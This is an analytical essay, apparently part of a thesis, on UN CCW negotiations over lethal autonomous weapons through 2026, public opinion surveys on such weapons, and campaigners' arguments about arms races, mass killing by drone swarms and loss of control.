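When campaigners called for meaningful human control in 2013, they meant control over each individual strike. Governments in the CCW gradually accepted the word "control" but kept changing the adjective before it. By November 2024 the rolling text would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft no longer contained that prohibition. It stated instead that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through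 the measures just described.

The campaign did not treat the new adjective, "context-appropriate", as a defeat. Article 36, the British group that had reported on the 2013 debate, called both the "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" phrases "overarching shorthand" for the human element, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. This is reasonable up to a point, since "meaningful" was never precise either, and the measures on time, area and targets matter more than the label. But "context-appropriate" makes it easier to argue that very little control is appropriate in some contexts.

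The more serious change is in the purpose of control. The December draft requires human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons comply with the law. If a machine could comply reliably without them, that reason for requiring them would no longer apply. The CCW's wording follows Human Rights Watch's argument from the right to life and leaves out Heyns's demand for deliberation. It replaces the fear of wrongful killing with a practical safeguard, and addresses the objection to delegation only while the machines are unreliable.

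In the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, governments debated the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control over the system. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the system's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the system. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

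Ireland proposed a stricter rule, under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore made the most practical objection. It said that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. This distinction is sensible for anti-missile systems, but accepting it for weapons that target people would mean giving up most of the objection to delegating decisions to kill, which is why the ICRC wanted a separate rule for those weapons.

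### The proposed ban on targeting people

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep the chair's July draft as a baseline and add two provisions. One would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had contained a similar limit, and the ICRC complained that the chair had removed it. The other would prohibit developing or using weapons that are designed or used to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. This wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty that banned those mines.

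The ICRC gave three reasons for the rule. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It expected that once the weapons existed, police forces would be tempted to use them, probably in breach of the human rights rules on necessity and last resort. It also warned that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might get hold of them. The second reason is a human rights argument, although the ICRC is devoted to humanitarian law and was speaking in a humanitarian law forum. The rule would also make mass killing harder.

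This rule would do more than any clause in the experts' drafts to preserve the original concerns. It would keep machines from selecting human beings as targets, however accurate the machines were, and a ban on development would apply before a government could use the weapons against demonstrators or a militia could buy them. But an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the four soldiers inside without anyone having deliberated over their deaths. The rule also would not restrain swarms built to destroy missiles or submarines, which Tamburrini saw as creating a danger of nuclear war.

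Bonnie Docherty, representing Human Rights Watch, asked the experts on 1 September to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". In her statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she said that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people and that the draft should refer to human rights law, but that these changes "can wait for negotiations".

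Campaigners had a good tactical reason to wait. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states jointly addressed the draft in September 2025. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of it, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Reopening the draft to add contested rules might have split that majority and given opponents an excuse to remove other provisions.

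### Which law applies

The chair's paper required states to use the weapons in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Docherty welcomed this phrase because it recognised that other areas of law, including human rights law, also applied.

Other delegations understood the phrase the same way but disagreed over it. Panama said humanitarian law is not the only law that applies in armed conflict. Bangladesh named human rights obligations, state responsibility and international criminal law, and warned against accidentally narrowing the legal framework. Israel objected that the paragraph dealt with armed conflict and that the wording risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes". The United States proposed a different formula, which the United Kingdom and Canada supported. The British representative said it matched the convention's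 preamble and covered all relevant obligations, and she suggested a version with the words "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

The chair circulated a revised report on 3 September and, according to that day's United Nations transcript, explained that he had brought this paragraph into line with the preamble. Presenting the adopted report a week later, he described control and human judgement as a requirement for complying with "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Speech-recognition software produced both transcripts, but together with the British statement they make it nearly certain that the wording changed as the United States had wanted, and did so before the last night.

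IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that Human Rights Watch afterwards described the result as a narrowing from international law in general to humanitarian law. The new phrase is slightly wider than that, because the right to life continues in wartime and a lawyer can still argue that it belongs to the international law applicable in armed conflict. But the phrase no longer suggests rules for police, prisons and borders in peacetime. The earlier wording was the only part of the report that might have reflected the fear of domestic repression, and only on a generous reading, which the new wording does not allow.

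### What the experts deleted

On 3 September the chair also removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He said that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He added that the paragraph might return in negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia, which had wanted the report to address the risk that transferred weapons would be diverted, said that the subject needed further work.

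Most delegations that spoke that day were ready to accept what remained. Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. But on 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, says that diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room.

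According to IANS, they removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch added that the references to explainability, traceability, design and development had also been removed. Governments confirmed parts of this account in public, which is useful because the *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the lost provisions. Panama regretted that the adopted report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

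France listed the limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements. The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still explaining how it understood that clause on the afternoon or early evening of 4 September, before the final closed meeting. The experts therefore probably cut the clause, which was the provision closest to loss of control, in the last few hours. The United States later said the group had needed more time on the modification of systems.

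The deletion of the human review is harder to trace. The December draft contains no separate duty to review targets, only a requirement that a human assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The *Post*'s sources may have meant a later version of that clause.

| Strand | Guiding principles, 2019 | General Assembly, 2023 | Draft, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
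|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful killing | Humanitarian law applies | Humanitarian and human rights law apply (preamble) | Bans on unlawful weapons and uses, measures against bias | Prohibitions kept, predictability and reliability deleted |
| Delegation to machines | "Human-machine interaction" | Views sought on the role of humans | "Human judgement and control", ethical considerations | "Control and human judgement", ethics deleted |
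| Accountability | Human responsibility retained | – | Its own section | Kept, practical details left open |
| Domestic repression | – | Human rights law named (preamble) | – | – |
| Mass killing by few people | Acquisition by terrorists "considered" | Proliferation to non-state actors (preamble) | Limits on scale and number of engagements | Measures of control |
| Arms races, escalation, loss of control | Proliferation "considered" | Arms race, lower threshold for conflict (preamble) | Limits on transfer and on changes to the mission, deactivation | Limits on transfer and on changes to the mission deleted |

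The adopted report still gave governments an agreed description of the weapons, which they had lacked for a decade. The chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It apparently excludes weapons sent against a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, but it covers systems that choose among a whole class of targets. This distinction fits the idea behind the delegation objection, that a person should decide whom to attack, although that person may choose only the formation and not the individual soldiers in it.

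Governments disagreed about what they had adopted. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. It added that even the word "must" in the report referred only to duties each state already had. If that reading prevails, none of the strands gained any legal effect beyond what existing law already gave it.

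### The November mandate

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold writes that a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

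By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an ordinary protocol again. Overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, but the presumption was later dropped. At about two in the morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

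Press reports focused mostly on the verb, which concerns whether the outcome will bind anyone. Anews reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this remained possible. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter as much for the fears behind the campaign, because governments have promised to work for two years on an instrument that does not have to forbid anything. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference's president as saying that they would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. That agenda does not obviously cover peacetime policing or arms races.

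Russia was the most determined opponent of binding rules. In September it had told the other parties that existing law was sufficient, that the weapons had big advantages, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The American role is less clear. Løvold holds both countries responsible. RBC-Ukraine's November 2026 report, relaying *The Guardian*, says that diplomats accused Russia of stalling in bad faith, while the United States sought a consensus statement but would not accept a binding treaty.

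RBC-Ukraine also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, against more than 100 states that wanted new law. France was probably more flexible than this suggests, because it had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. The same report counts China among the states open to a protocol, but China had asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

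### Why the rights wording is missing

The simplest explanation is that the CCW deals with humanitarian law. This accounts well for the lack of any mention of domestic repression, and for the British and Indian preference for keeping the talks where they were, but not for everything. Panama and Bangladesh argued for a reference to wider international law within the convention's own subject, armed conflict. Ethical considerations stayed in the draft until the final session, which suggests that delegations thought them within the forum's competence. A text about arms races, one of the large-scale risks, would also have fit the convention's purposes, since its 1980 preamble expresses the wish to contribute to "the ending of the arms race".

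The consensus rule explains how a few governments could remove wording that most accepted, and why they did so late, when delegations that had worked for three years could choose only between a weaker report and none. The comparison with New York supports this, since largely the same governments, voting there by majority, had named both human rights law and the arms race in 2023. But the rule does not explain the whole difference. An Assembly preamble commits a government to very little, and some states may accept in New York what they would resist in a text that could become a treaty.

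Israel's statement is the best evidence that governments opposed the rights wording itself, because Israel gave its fear of other legal regimes as the reason. It is less clear whether the United States, Britain and Canada wanted to exclude human rights law or simply to use words that every party had already accepted. The press account is the only evidence of who deleted ethical considerations, and there is no public explanation for the deletion.

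Campaigners' choices played a smaller part. Human Rights Watch said that references to human rights law could wait, but it is doubtful that insisting would have secured one, because the draft already lacked such references months before Docherty spoke and a single objection would have kept them out. Stop Killer Robots had also adapted its case to the forum. In March 2026, it told the experts that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), an argument that can be made without referring to rights. Russia had also set a condition on such groups' participation. According to the United Nations transcript, it said at the opening of the last session that its agreement to the rules of procedure would lapse if non-governmental organisations accused any state.

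Campaigners' choices explain the absence of arms races from the texts better than they explain the absence of human rights. In her statement, Docherty asked for references to human rights law at a later stage, but did not ask for any to arms races or escalation, then or later. The ICRC raised proliferation only as a reason to ban weapons aimed at people. The drafts governments discussed never contained a clause on competition between states, so governments did not have to remove one.

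## Opinion polls and survey experiments

Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing from dignity partly because they thought most people reject autonomous weapons on gut feeling rather than legal grounds. Polls since 2013 have usually found more people against the weapons than for them, but it is harder to establish why. If the weapons come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, people who mainly fear mistakes may accept them, but those who believe a machine should never decide to kill will still reject them.

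### How many people are opposed, and the reasons they choose

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch claimed that a large number of people found the idea of fully autonomous weapons "shocking and unacceptable". It wanted governments to consider these people's views when interpreting the Martens clause, which appeals to public conscience. Its evidence was anecdotal, as openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* noted, so Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to find out how common the reaction was. About 55 per cent opposed the weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Soldiers presumably know more about combat than most respondents,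 so their answers are evidence against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance of war, though some of them may want to keep making such decisions themselves. Carpenter added in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that people who were unsure leaned towards precaution.

The market research company Ipsos carried out much larger polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In December 2018 it questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, explained how these differ from drones, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Overall, 61 per cent opposed this and 22 per cent supported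 it. Opposition ranged from 78 per cent in Turkey to 37 per cent in India, where half the respondents supported using the weapons.

Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign at the time, began its press release by saying that these people opposed developing the weapons, although Ipsos had asked only about using them. It also concluded that opposition was growing, because a similar poll in January 2017 had found 56 per cent opposed. But Ipsos had since reworded the question slightly and added three countries. In less than two years, opposition also rose by 24 percentage points in China and fell by 10 in Russia, changes large enough to suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

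In 2018, Ipsos asked opponents of lethal autonomous weapons what concerned them most. Two-thirds were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 per cent that they would be unaccountable. Ipsos found nearly the same figures in 2020. In one recent survey, 42 per cent of opponents worried about technical malfunctions.

The answer about a moral line states the delegation objection almost exactly, so these polls are the best evidence that the objection is popular, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Two-thirds of the 61 per cent who were opposed chose that answer, which is about 40 per cent of everyone Ipsos questioned. Ipsos also supplied the answer's wording and mentioned moral implications in its introduction, and Jason Millar and AJung Moon warn in *How to Engage the Public* that the framing of such questions can bias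 the answers. Respondents could choose the moral answer without considering any trade-off, since Ipsos did not ask what they would give up to keep machines from killing.

A moral objection may also be about consequences. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two large American surveys to separate whether people hold their view as a moral conviction from whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results, two questions that polls tend to merge. It found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had different reasons and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A person who thinks it deeply wrong to endanger civilians could sincerely tell Ipsos that the weapons cross a moral line, but could come to support them if they turned out to protect civilians better.

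A 2018 YouGov poll in Germany, cited by Rosert and Sauer, found 71 per cent of respondents against giving artificial intelligence control of weapons in war. Ipsos found a similar 72 per cent in Germany the same year, though control of weapons can mean much more than the decision to kill.

Younger people were more likely to support using the weapons. In an earlier Ipsos poll of 11,500 adults, 29 per cent of those under 35 did, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. Among Americans the figures were 41 and 28 per cent, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. A single poll cannot show whether people keep their views as they age or grow more cautious. If they keep them, opposition will shrink and Sparrow's argument from convention will weaken.

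### Troops, rivals and science fiction

Horowitz suspected that people who opposed lethal autonomous weapons in the abstract might accept them in particular circumstances. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which he varied what Americans read before answering. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

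Carpenter thought this was the wrong way to measure public conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), arguing among other things that a plain question can mistake dislike of weapons in general for dislike of autonomy. Both had a point. If a pacifist opposes every new weapon, her opposition to this one is little evidence of an objection to autonomy. But people may approve of something they think wrong in order to save their own soldiers, so their approval does not show that they had no objection.

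Kevin Young and Carpenter's survey experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), examined whether science fiction also influences opinion. The answer in its subtitle is "Yes and No". The question matters to a campaign that chose the name "killer robots". If films about armed machines make people hostile to real ones, part of the opposition in polls is a fear of machines running out of control, which has more to do with the large-scale risks than with dignity.

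### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

The most useful experiments vary how accurate the machine is said to be. Most opponents of the weapons probably believe both that machines make more mistakes than humans and that machines should not decide to kill, and an ordinary poll cannot separate these beliefs. Researchers can remove the first reason by telling respondents that the machine is at least as accurate as a human. Respondents who still reject the weapon hold something like the delegation objection, while those who now accept it mainly feared error.

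Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka ran a survey experiment for *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), with funding from Charles University in Prague. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents said whether they preferred a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Some were told nothing about accuracy, while others read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

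| What respondents read about mistakes | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones make equally many | 2.0 times | 13% |
| The piloted drone makes somewhat more | 10.2 times | 61% |
| The piloted drone makes many more | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

The odds are the number of people choosing the autonomous drone divided by the number choosing the piloted one. Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 per cent and the ratios, and the other shares are rough calculations from those figures.

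Nearly nine in ten respondents still wanted a human pilot when told that the two drones were equally accurate. This seems to show that most Americans hold something like the delegation objection, though some respondents may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the story without any figures and, on average, put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. A sentence about data from earlier operations may not have changed beliefs that strong. But even those in the smaller survey who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot, so doubts about accuracy probably do not explain the whole preference.

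A large majority preferred the pilot, but a majority preferred the machine once it was slightly more accurate. Most respondents therefore seem to prefer a human decision only if it does not lead to more civilian deaths. At most the remaining third, who chose the pilot even when the machine was far more accurate, treated delegation as "an overriding consideration", as Heyns had called it. In the checkpoint example, the majority would presumably choose the machine that kills two harmless drivers over the guard who kills five.

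Respondents could prefer the autonomous drone in this story without supporting autonomous weapons. They could not reject both drones, and someone who wants a treaty against the weapons might still choose the drone that kills fewer villagers once the commander has decided to attack. Rosendorf and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they write that if the weapons prove more reliable than human-operated systems, "the public will support them". They showed that Americans would choose the more accurate of two weapons in one imaginary operation, but did not test what people would think of a government that bought thousands of autonomous weapons.

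Research on other life-and-death decisions has produced similar results. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviews studies of how ordinary people judge artificial agents. When asked how humans and machines should decide, many people applied the same norms to both. People who do this will judge a weapon mostly by what it does.

### Whether people think in terms of dignity

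Rosendorf and colleagues also tested the campaign's arguments about accountability and dignity. One group read that the two drones made the same number of mistakes and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference to which drone they chose. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it. Accountability, which the CCW's texts preserved better than any other concern, seems to have had little influence on these respondents.

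To study dignity, the researchers surveyed the original respondents again a month later, and 836 took part. They asked how far people agreed that even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also described an autonomous machine for executing prisoners and asked whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were more likely to prefer the piloted drone. But the item about only humans killing humans nearly restates the delegation objection, so people who agreed with it would be expected to want a human to decide. The association also depended on accuracy, as many people who cared about dignity were willing to set that concern aside once the piloted drone made even modestly more mistakes.

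The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity more directly. Forty-one per cent thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. When respondents in the main experiment answered in their own words, they mostly worried that software would fail to recognise civilians. Some wanted a human to do the killing on principle, or said that computers have no compassion, but the researchers found no good evidence that anyone connected this with dignity. Many people thus share part of the campaign's moral objection but do not describe it in terms of dignity.

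These results support half of Rosert and Sauer's case for putting dignity first. The argument about civilian casualties would probably lose force quickly as the machines improved, but concern about dignity also mattered less when the machine was more accurate. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining the moral argument with the one about accidents. Nobody in their experiment read an argument about dignity, so one might still persuade people who would not have thought of dignity themselves.

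### Outside the United States

Most experiments have used American respondents, but Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later joined Anja Dahlmann in a study of the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, *Mind over Metal*. It again varied the risk of hitting the wrong target. It also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, since people might approve of almost any weapon against terrorists. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Germans reacted to accuracy much as Americans did, although polls have found Germans considerably more opposed to autonomous weapons.

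The largest recent survey is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries between January and March 2026, with funding from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. British respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable (5.5). But when asked how appropriate it would be for a defence system to detect and destroy enemy units by itself, they averaged 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Germans agreed as strongly with the principle of human control (6.2) and rated the system at 4.2, slightly above the middle.

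In all nine countries, respondents found this system the least acceptable of six military uses of artificial intelligence, which also included analysing satellite images and suggesting targets for air strikes. The objection to delegation is therefore real and widespread, but people apply it less strictly to a concrete case than their answers about the principle suggest. They may have objected less to this example because the system was defensive and "enemy units" could mean vehicles.

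Jungherr and colleagues also compared what predicts support. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy lowered people's ratings of the autonomous system (coefficient −0.17), but believing that artificial intelligence benefits society raised them far more (0.74 on the same scale). Across all six uses, moral opposition made practically no difference. The survey format may explain some of this, because people who tend to pick high numbers would appear both to oppose lethal autonomy and to approve of military uses, which would hide part of the real conflict between the two. Still, campaigners have little reason from these results to expect that people who object to killer robots will also object to software that recommends targets, which Human Rights Watch began campaigning against separately.

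### Rights messages and warnings about war

None of these studies directly compared a message about human rights with a warning about arms races or mass killing. A direct test would give one group an argument from dignity, another a warning that rival governments were racing to build the weapons, and a third a warning that a few people could use them for a massacre. It would then ask all three groups about a treaty. Without such a test, nobody can say whether rights language persuades more people than the warnings in the Berlin Statement would have.

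The nearest evidence concerns arms races and suggests that a warning could backfire. In Horowitz's 2016 experiments, hearing that others were developing the weapons made Americans want them more. He said in a talk, covered in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), that people's moral qualms went away when adversaries were already deploying the technology. He also said that people were more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality.

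Jungherr and colleagues similarly found that people who worried more about artificial intelligence in general, including about losing control over their lives and about threats to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military uses. The researchers suggest that some of these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, but they could not test this. A habit of picking high numbers might explain this result too.

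If the effect is real, campaigners had a practical reason to talk about individual victims, because fear of a rival's weapons can lead people to support either a treaty or a larger arsenal. There is no evidence that they chose rights language for this reason. Horowitz's respondents learned only that others were building the weapons, whereas a campaigner would add that a treaty could stop everyone from building them.

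Even a message that convinced the public might not change governments' positions. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018, a month before the Ipsos poll, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated that they would not support negotiating a treaty. In the poll, 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed the weapons, as did 59 per cent of Russians and 52 per cent of Americans. Brazil had joined Austria and Chile in formally proposing negotiations on binding rules, although only 46 per cent of Brazilians in the poll opposed the weapons. None of these surveys measured whether people who opposed the weapons voted on the issue or wrote to anyone about it. The researchers also did not question the diplomats who negotiate in Geneva, and Rosendorf and colleagues caution that political elites and soldiers may think quite differently from the general public.

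## Warnings made without rights language: arms races, mass killing and loss of control

Some opponents of autonomous weapons made their case almost entirely by warning of arms races and massacres. In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, had helped organise the letter. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, the institute's co-founder Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories.

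### The 2015 letter and "Slaughterbots"

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called the choice between starting and preventing an arms race "the key question for humanity today". It said that a global race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead, and that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that every significant military power could mass-produce the weapons because they need no rare or costly materials, and that terrorists, dictators and warlords would sooner or later buy them on the black market. The letter supported a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", the campaign's own phrase.

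The signatories did not mention human rights, dignity or accountability, but the abuses they described would be among the worst human rights violations. They wrote about dictators who want to control their people, warlords who want to carry out ethnic cleansing, and weapons suited to "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". The warning about dictators covered domestic repression, the concern that depends most on human rights law. The signatories also made mass killing one of their main arguments, two years after Heyns had hardly mentioned it. They did not raise the objection to delegating the decision to kill to machines, and they accepted that artificial intelligence could make battlefields safer for civilians.

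They also had a professional motive. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists who do not want to build weapons, and feared that colleagues who built them would turn the public against their whole field.

The institute and Russell put the same fears into a short film, "Slaughterbots", in November 2017. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes how, in the film, a drone of about 100 grams recognises a particular person, attaches itself to his head and explodes, and terrorists later send such drones against a university. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* recounts a sales pitch in which a bomber drops $25 million worth of drones, "enough to kill half a city", and the salesman adds that he means "the bad half". The buyer picks the victims by age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity. Russell appears at the end to warn that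 the technology already exists, and Common Dreams (2017) quotes him as saying that "the window to act is closing fast".

### How a few people could kill many

Guns, tanks and aircraft need crews, so an army that wants to kill more people usually has to involve more of its own, any of whom may refuse, desert or tell a journalist. Remote-controlled weapons keep their crews out of danger but still need them. Suppose 100 pilots set out to kill 100,000 people with small drones, and each attack kills one person and takes ten minutes (the figures are invented). Each pilot would have to carry out 1,000 attacks, which would take a week without sleep, and most of the intended victims would have hidden by then. If software finds the victims, five people can release all the drones at once. The number of deaths then depends on how many drones they can buy and deliver, and hardly at all on how many people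 are willing to kill.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who works with the Future of Life Institute, estimated the costs behind this argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He thought that mass production could bring the cost of such a drone down to 100 dollars. If half the drones failed, each death would cost 200 dollars, and he doubled that to cover delivery. At 400 dollars a death, killing 100,000 people would cost 40 million dollars, and the drones might fit in one shipping container. By his figures, 25 million dollars would pay for about 62,500 deaths, so the salesman in the film was exaggerating unless the city was small.

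Aguirre classes these drones as weapons of mass destruction because one person can use them to kill many people with little organisational support. Unlike nuclear weapons, they can discriminate between targets and leave buildings standing, and he expects both differences to make people more willing to use them. An attacker who would hesitate to destroy a city might persuade himself that he was killing only those who deserved it.

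In the mass-killing argument, the danger is that a warlord could have his drones kill the members of a group he wanted to destroy and spare everyone else. Machines that were better at telling people apart would strengthen this argument, but they would weaken the campaign's first objection, made by Human Rights Watch in "Losing Humanity", that machines could not make such distinctions.

A sceptical reader raised serious practical objections in a reply beneath Aguirre's essay. The reader pointed out that drones costing 100 dollars fly about 100 metres, while those that fly several kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm from a single container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The first explosions would alert everyone else, most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and the batteries would soon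 run out. The reader also doubted that terrorists could assemble hundreds of thousands of drones, or that an army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them.

These objections apply more to an attack by a terrorist cell than to one by a government. A government can use many launch points, buy better drones and attack a town whose inhabitants it has already disarmed and surrounded. Russell, Tegmark and others made a similar point in 2018 in reply to "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'", an article by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. According to Turchin, they argued that states may have reasons to build large drone armies and that defending against small drones is hard.

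In a 2022 study of military artificial intelligence, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke asked whether drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought it unlikely in the near future. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about 48.5 million dollars, so a state that already has nuclear weapons would save little by switching to drones. Production was also a limit. At Aguirre's failure rate, a million deaths would take two million drones, and a 2019 forecast expected armies to buy only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, although consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone. The military forecast predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and is poor evidence of what armies would buy now, but the argument that states already have other means of killing on that scale still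 holds.

### Machines that react to machines

A war between two automated forces could also kill a great many people without anyone having planned it. Jürgen Altmann, who had helped to found ICRAC, and Frank Sauer made this case in an academic journal article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They distinguished two kinds of instability. In an arms race, each side's new weapons lead the other to build more. In a crisis, the weapons give each side a reason to attack before it has time to find out what is happening.

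The arms race argument starts from the radio link between a drone and its operator, which an enemy can jam and which delays every command. An autonomous drone reacts sooner, so it beats one that waits for commands. Once one side removes the operator, the other has a strong reason to do the same. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor who was "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

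The two forces then meet, perhaps while patrolling the same strait. Neither side has tested its software against the other's, because both keep theirs secret. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, nearby ships' defences fire too, and within a minute both governments have lost ships and must decide whether they are at war. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, wrote that nobody could train for, test or truly foresee such a sequence. If either side also fears that swarms could find its nuclear missiles, it has a reason to launch the missiles before it loses them.

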